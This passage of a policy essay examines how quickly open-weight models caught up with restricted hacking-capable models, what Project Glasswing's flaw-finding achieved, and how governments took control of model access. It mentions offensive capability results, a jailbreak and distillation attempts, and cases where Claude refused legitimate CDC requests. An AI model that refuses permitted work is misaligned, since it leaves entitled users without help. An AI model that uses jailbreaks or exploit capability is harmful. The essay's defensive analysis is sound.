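OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI tested both models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3. No earlier model had finished it. Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

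Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were less alike than early comparisons suggested. Some of those comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles, scoring 71% to Mythos Preview's 66%.

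GPT-5.5 was a closed model with its own safeguards, so its release didn't by itself make premise 6 false, but it gave misusers a second provider to try.

| Model | How people could get it | Days after Mythos Preview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | API, 23 April | 16 | Close on some hacking tests, well behind on exploits |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights, 16 June | 70 | Reached step 11 of the 32-step attack on average |
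| Kimi K3 | Open weights, due by 27 July | 111 | Reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights, 4 November | 211 | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three newer, harder ranges |

How soon an equivalent model appears depends on what counts as equivalent, as Kimi K3 shows. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the best American models averaged 76%. Those models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. But it finished the 32-step attack once, which no model had done before Mythos.

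A one-in-ten success rate would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying, since ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, though, each failure might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than it was overall. If Moonshot distilled it from Claude, as a US official alleges, Claude's classifiers would have kept advanced hacking out of the training data. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards spoiled an attempt to copy its hacking skills. If it is right, classifiers would lengthen the time other developers need to catch up in the fields the classifiers cover.

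A weaker model can also be capable enough for a particular attack. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim would only have to click once.

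The closest match for Mythos, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports results from three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model finished the hardest range. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably a fair substitute for both, at least for attacks on whole networks. On this measure, the capabilities Anthropic first restricted on 7 April were available for download about seven months later, or about five months after Mythos 5 launched in June.

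Moonshot had even tried to make its model worse at hacking. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity-related data from the text and practice tasks it used in training, while keeping general programming skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been even better at hacking without this step, but its results support the suspicion that hacking ability is hard to filter out of a model that programs well.

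Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk rule whose baseline includes closed models, so it allows Moonshot to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as the best one any company has released. The rule doesn't account for the safeguards that closed models have.

### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

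*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes the economics behind this pattern. The cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability falls as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. More developers can therefore afford that level each year (the "access effect"). Every developer can also get a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"), and the developers with the most money can use this effect to reach new abilities first.

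A simple formula shows how the access effect produces a lag. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the leader trains with *r* times as much computing as a follower. If nothing else differs, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

log *r* / log *g* years.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would be about two years behind if requirements fell threefold each year.

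In practice, followers have been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the general index. If more efficient training alone explained this, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance would have to be falling more than a hundredfold each year. It seems more likely that followers also benefit from leaders' work through published research, second-hand practice environments and distillation.

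The cost of using a model falls too. AISI estimates that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models within a year. The hardware requirements of the biggest open-weight models therefore protect against poorer misusers only temporarily.

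Because of the performance effect, the best-funded developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives them a chance to test for it and warn others. Others will be able to get the same ability later because of the access effect, even if the first developer keeps its model behind an API. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore advise governments to prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available, by building defences or limiting access to computing power.

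Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag stays constant. In December AISI concluded that their lag in hacking had broadly stayed the same since July, while their hacking ability had increased. A lead of a few months may be enough for defenders who can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. The lead would help much less if a model became good enough to help build a biological weapon, because having a better model would not cure the victims.

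### What could lengthen the lag

Controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic supports, are meant to limit foreign developers' computing power. In the formula, halving a follower's computing power adds log 2 / log *g* years to the lag. That is seven to eight months if requirements fall threefold a year, but less than two months if followers improve a hundredfold a year, through copying or any other means. Chip controls therefore work best when combined with limits on what followers can copy. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so a shortage could slow them in ways the formula leaves out.

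The US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. If so, the success of its Kimi K3 model is weak evidence of how well properly enforced controls would work.

A government could instead forbid developers to publish the weights of dangerous models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. In June, the US government was able to effectively take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market with an export order because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. It cannot do the same to a file that a Chinese company has put online.

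Raschka's figures show that an American ban on publishing model weights would achieve little by itself. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind. The lag would still have been 93 days if American companies had published no weights, but up to 177 days if Chinese companies had published none. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

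In October, China proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and to restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. The rules are still a draft. They would matter most for the lag before an equivalent model is released if they covered general models that are good at hacking, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, as well as specialised tools.

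Chinese companies could also decide that selling access pays better than publishing weights. Alibaba already offers some of its models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API. But if one strong developer keeps publishing weights, the others can delay the release of an equivalent open-weight model only until that developer catches up with them.

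## What defenders do with the time that restriction buys

Premise 7 is that the delay gained by restricting access is worth having. If open-weight models catch up within two to ten months, defenders have that long to prepare for attacks they can already foresee. The delay does them little good if they carry on as they would have anyway.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time that restriction buys an "adaptation buffer". Toner, an AI policy researcher, is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She shares their worry about terrorists but thinks this kind of non-proliferation would fail, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once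 someone has achieved it.

A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop everyone from getting AI help with engineering smallpox, it has to watch more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

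The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release or by forecasting earlier. Toner favours both, and thinks the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months is useful. She objects only to treating restriction as a lasting solution. For models that help novices make known pathogens, she thinks the buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving such help.

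Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several dangers might arrive at once, or the defences might take too long to build. Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer would then end without anyone releasing a new model, and no gatekeeper could prevent it.

### The resilience argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want most of the effort to go into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience was their main answer to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, they defended that position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the same institute. They argue that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint,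 so one advance that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and that the damage would be greater if everyone had relied on the chokepoint and neglected other defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controls on the spread of AI become less practical as more developers appear, and that such controls also hinder good uses.

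Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone can download one, including attackers, but defenders had better access to their own systems, and fuzzers became standard defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the internet's early years were painful, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites and search engines.

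Fuzzers are a precedent for only part of what Mythos Preview does. When a fuzzer crashes a program, someone still has to work out whether the crash matters and how to exploit it. Mythos Preview can do that work too, and its lead over other models was largest in exploits. The history of fuzzers is therefore better evidence for sharing tools that find flaws than for sharing tools that exploit them.

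Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restriction may help in the short run. They would use the time to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have little capacity to defend themselves. They say governments have neglected this work because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a problem for their own proposal, because a government that hasn't organised such an effort in years is unlikely to manage it in a few months.

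### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing is the fullest trial of an adaptation buffer so far. Its partners, about 50 at first and 200 after June, were to repair important software before attackers had a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its first partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

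Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. The result is still among the most useful from the project because Mozilla fixed the flaws it found.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports much larger totals. Partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of these high or critical. The partner figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

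These are counts of flaws found, not flaws fixed. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, outsiders can't see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check most of what Glasswing achieved.

### From suspected flaws to patches

Outsiders can follow the open-source part much better, because Anthropic publishes running totals for the more than 1,000 projects it scanned. The count starts with "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. A security firm then reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who have to write and release a fix. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports and verify them themselves.

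Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
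| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them as real. That rate is weak evidence about the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking candidates for review first. Someone else may also have already reported a confirmed flaw, or the maintainers may not intend to fix it. Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for only 62%.

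Schneier objected in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and called the data "fishy". At the time, Anthropic knew of patches for 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. It gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send fewer reports.

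The first reason had weakened by November, nearly seven months after the launch, although more than two-thirds of the reports had gone out since 22 May. Overload looks like the lasting problem. In the 164 days after 22 May, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The danger is smaller than the backlog suggests, because some reports are mistaken, many concern minor flaws, and Anthropic misses some of the fixes.

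Two days after the November count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 at attacking networks. At least by that measure, the time that restriction bought had run out, and almost nine in ten of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch. The 629 patches are still worth having, but defenders spent most of those months building up a backlog of unpatched flaws.

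Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue. Its partners use Mythos Preview to find flaws and write patches, though AI-written patches can introduce new flaws and someone has to review them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a new fund that will give $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate the work. The credits pay for computing, so they help only to the extent that automation can replace maintainers' scarce time.

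### What critics can check

Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's complaint about withheld details. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. This can show what Anthropic had found, but not that the flaw was important, and it doesn't cover the partners' findings, which are much more numerous.

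Publishing the details at once would have satisfied Schneier but also helped attackers, so the delay is reasonable for flaws without a patch. The risk to security is a weaker reason to withhold figures from the partner survey, since Anthropic could say how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners had fixed without describing any of them.

Another critique, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes in the public records. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick attributes the gap between 217 and 629 to VulnCheck's method, which uses the status that Anthropic's list gives each finding, while the 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. The higher count is probably closer to the truth, though still low.

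VulnCheck also tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, and it may be right. But there would also be few attacks if defenders found the flaws first and fixed them in time.

Between early September and early November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. When a defender does so, Glasswing's contribution shrinks but users are safer. The same delay also gives criminals time to find the flaw, which they won't report.

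Some of the reports are a burden to maintainers. In October Anthropic started a free scanning service for open-source projects that ask to join. Anthropic concedes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to check what its models find, and the service moves some of that checking to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many from all sources.

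### Why a patch can help attackers

Releasing a patch protects the people who install it but endangers those who don't, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. Anthropic counts 629 fixes that maintainers have released, but nobody knows how many users have installed them.

Suppose a program with a million users releases a security patch, and each week half of those who still have the old version update. An attacker who needs four weeks to turn the patch into a working exploit will find 62,500 people still exposed, while one with an AI model that does it in a day will find about 906,000. If automatic updates instead reached half of the remaining users every day, the slow attacker would find practically nobody, and the fast one would find 500,000.

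Restricting models that write exploits protects people after a patch is released as well as before, because attackers take longer to use what the patch reveals. That protection was already weakening in 2026, as Lee's cheap attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed. A programme like Glasswing also carries a risk, because every patch it produces hints at the flaw it fixes. If users update slowly, many patches together give attackers a long list of flaws to try.

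For this reason, Anthropic tells developers to release fixes faster and press users harder to install them. It also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs for detecting break-ins.

The emergency PHP fixes of October 2026 were a harder test. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit the programming language, which runs an estimated 70% of websites, had found two critical flaws. The fixes came out on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

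Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. Defenders can evidently move fast when a flaw is famous and the owners of large sites are paying attention. But five days is a short time, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for months. Most of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's queue will never get this much attention.

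### How fast defence can move

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare fields by whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain most if they wouldn't have found the knowledge themselves and have the skill to use it. Defenders gain most if publication brings more people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to distribute.

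Disclosing a software flaw is unusually likely to help defenders more than attackers, because one programmer can write a fix that is easy to copy, and attackers may already have known about the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against simply adopting the disclosure norms of computer security. Many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which are much harder to fix than code.

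The fields where people most fear AI misuse differ widely in how quickly a defence can reach those who need it:

| What needs protection | The defence | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own servers | The company repairs its own code | Hours to weeks |
| Browsers and phones | The developer sends an automatic update | Days to months |
| Volunteer-run software built into other products | Maintainers write a fix and each product adopts it | Weeks to years |
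| Industrial and medical devices | Owners update or replace the equipment | Often years, sometimes never |
| People, against a new pathogen | Vaccines and drugs | Usually years |
| People, against many pathogens at once | Protective equipment, disease monitoring, checks on DNA orders | Months to years, and possible in advance |

Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and in December British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that had been tested in full trials. Most people waited months longer for a dose. Even the time to authorisation, about eleven months, is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

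A short delay also helps more with patching software than with developing vaccines. Each patch protects users as soon as they install it, so defenders who get only half the time they need can still do half the work. A few extra months may not produce any usable doses of a vaccine, because it protects nobody until it is finished and scientists can't begin one against a pathogen that nobody has seen.

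For biology, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and investing in vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an attacker who knows what to make still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten control over these now. A few months could be enough to write stricter rules for DNA orders, but not to develop a universal flu vaccine. Biological defenses therefore need a longer delay or a much earlier start, which makes early forecasts of what models will be able to do especially valuable.

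### Whether broad access helps defenders

Anthropic didn't sign the July 2026 open letter, but it has supplied some of the best evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. In three weeks, customers of its scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. At that point, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches from its open-source scans, which used the much stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who owned the code, since a company can fix its own code at once, but fixes to open-source code have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

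So access helps most when it reaches the person who can change the software. Giving it to more outsiders who can only file reports may make things worse, because they add to the queue without helping to clear it. The signers' claim is also about open weights, whereas Opus 4.7 is a closed model behind an API, so those 2,100 patches support wide access with some safeguards. A downloaded model has advantages in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to analyse the attack on the company, but attackers get the same model on the same day.

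A gatekeeper can also waste the buffer by giving too few defenders access. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams outside Glasswing on 6 October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Before that, some customers could run Mythos 5 in the scanning product, but most vetted teams had only weaker models with reduced safeguards. A defender who joined that day had a 29-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, while some Glasswing partners had had seven months.

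Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the capability anyway. In cybersecurity, the answer mostly supports the signers. Attackers already had other models that could find ordinary flaws, so withholding that skill hurt defenders more than attackers. Withholding exploit writing, however, did give defenders an advantage while the delay lasted. The signers' argument is much weaker in biology, where a terrorist with a capable model might need only one success, while a vaccine developer with the same model still has to run trials and build factories.

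## Who decides who gets access, and who oversees them

Premise 8 is that the gatekeeper uses its power acceptably. A company that hosts a dangerous model decides which security firms may test with it and which virologists get full answers, and it makes money from the customers it lets in. Shevlane calls the centralisation of power an obvious criticism of structured access. Developers might make bad decisions about access, especially when they have something to sell, and outsiders may have no way to hold them to account.

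### Whether open release spreads power

Shevlane's first reply borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. If everyone in a town can download a program that makes fake nude pictures, the town still has no say in whether people make them. Shevlane thinks that talk of "democratization" confuses wide use of a technology with collective control over it, and that open release can get in the way of collective control, because a community can't enforce rules about a tool when anyone can run a private copy.

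The distinction is sound, but it doesn't favour a company's API either. An API customer has less freedom than someone who downloads a model, and no more say over the rules. Shevlane accepts this, and concludes that only a wider system of governance can share out the power that structured access gives the developer. The reply also leaves out the bargaining power of customers who can leave. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model when closed models refused to analyse the attack on it, and didn't have to persuade anyone. How useful that option is depends on the quality of the best model available for download.

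The second reply is that wide access doesn't necessarily help people with little power. Shevlane compares AI systems to handcuffs, which benefit police officers most even if everyone can get them, because the law lets officers use them to arrest people. Many AI systems similarly add to power that someone already has through legal authority, data or money. For example, employees can't use AI surveillance on their boss the way an employer can use it on staff.

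This argument is persuasive about surveillance but less so about computer security, where a small clinic can find the flaws in its own software without having authority over anyone. The comparison is also incomplete. Shevlane shows that open release may fall short of equality, but restricted release can favour the strong even more. The employer can buy its surveillance through an API too, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to about 50 organisations with widely used code, a group unlikely to include a small clinic.

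Shevlane adds that a gatekeeper could refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression, whereas nobody can refuse them a model whose files have been published. A company may find it hard to refuse its own government, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### Guarding too little and too much

A provider that hosts a model can block misuse, but hosting doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, the image generator of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on xAI's servers, so the company could have blocked any kind of request. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok post a version showing her in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared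 to show children.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

An API therefore offered little protection while xAI chose weak safeguards. It may even have done more harm than a downloadable image model, because the tool was on the same platform as the victims' photographs and took no skill to use. Once governments objected, though, xAI could change the service for all its users within weeks. The developers of open image models can't do that, and people still use those models for the same purpose.

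Providers can also refuse legitimate requests. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Few organisations have a better reason to ask for help with dangerous diseases, and a federal agency can get a provider's attention, whereas the security researcher whom OpenAI's verification system turned away had nobody to appeal to.

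### Profit and the charge of regulatory capture

Keeping a model behind an API lets a company charge for every request, which it couldn't do if anyone could copy the model file. Its safety measures can therefore also protect its sales. When Anthropic stops a rival from distilling Claude, it keeps an unguarded copy from spreading and a cheaper competitor from entering the market. Outsiders can't tell from the measure itself which of these the company cares about more.

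Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The theory is that a large company exaggerates the dangers of AI, governments respond with expensive rules, and smaller or more open competitors can't afford to comply.

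Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law whose heaviest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply answers the charge as it concerns start-ups, but not the worry about open weights, because a rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model would prevent developers of any size from releasing open weights.

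A second answer is that a claim can be true even if it profits the company making it. Z.AI, which publishes its models' weights, accepts that nobody can undo an open release, though it has no commercial reason to say so. One can also check how much a restriction hurts the business of the company that imposes it. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting Mythos Preview to a few partners, and Fable 5's wide safety margin annoyed paying customers. Anthropic's rule against using Claude to build competing models hurts its business very little. This check is imperfect because a company may gain publicity from having a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

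### The executive order of 2 June

Until the summer of 2026, American AI companies chose their own early users. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave the US government a role in choosing them. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to select those partners.

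The order describes this framework as voluntary and rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company can't sue under the order if officials leave it off the list of trusted partners.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of government-only access, and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The length matters because other developers keep working in the meantime. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. If rivals' progress doesn't depend on the release, 30 days of government-only access uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and 90 days would have used up between two-fifths and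 three-quarters. The loss is smaller if the company would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government acted unilaterally and sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality as requests came in, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

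The government had learned of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before sent one covering every foreigner in the world. The law also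 seems an odd fit for a jailbreak that, as far as anyone outside the government knows, concerned ordinary software flaws.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic promised the government more early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

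There is a case for an emergency power of this kind. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, leaving the models running during two weeks of testing could have been very harmful, and a company with a new product to sell is a poor judge of whether to pull it. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The June order had no published evidence and no expiry date.

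Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called the order to Anthropic the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The order worked within hours because Anthropic kept the model's weights on its own servers. Supporters of the gatekeeper approach count the provider's ability to withdraw a model as an advantage, but anyone who can give the provider orders has that ability too.

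### The disputed list of trusted partners

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests, though it had received no comparable order. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6. Two unnamed sources said the government was now dictating who could use the latest models, and one of them said Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each partner.

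A White House official denied this and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate. The executive order doesn't require anyone to take part, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best products for 19 days has a strong reason to agree to a request. Outsiders can't tell whether a given request carries a threat.

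CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration still hadn't published the testing framework it finished in August. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a place on the trusted-partner list as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. A bank on the list can fix its software before criminals have a comparable model, while a competitor off the list has to wait.

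This secrecy gives some support to the charge of regulatory capture, though not quite as Sacks made it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a test whose rules it hasn't seen, even if nobody meant to exclude it. But the framework seems to have been less restrictive of open models than a lobbyist for closed models would have wanted. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that lower-cost open models would be exempt from the review.

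The policy also divided Trump's supporters. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, warned in June that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the president's own strategy for beating China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). According to CNBC, he warned in July, when Kimi K3 came out, that the United States would lose the AI race by slowing itself down, because other countries would ignore its restrictions. This is premise 6 applied to governments, since trusted partners have an advantage only until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

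### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected to Anthropic's restrictions on how the US military could use Claude. The military had been using a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. The contract allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

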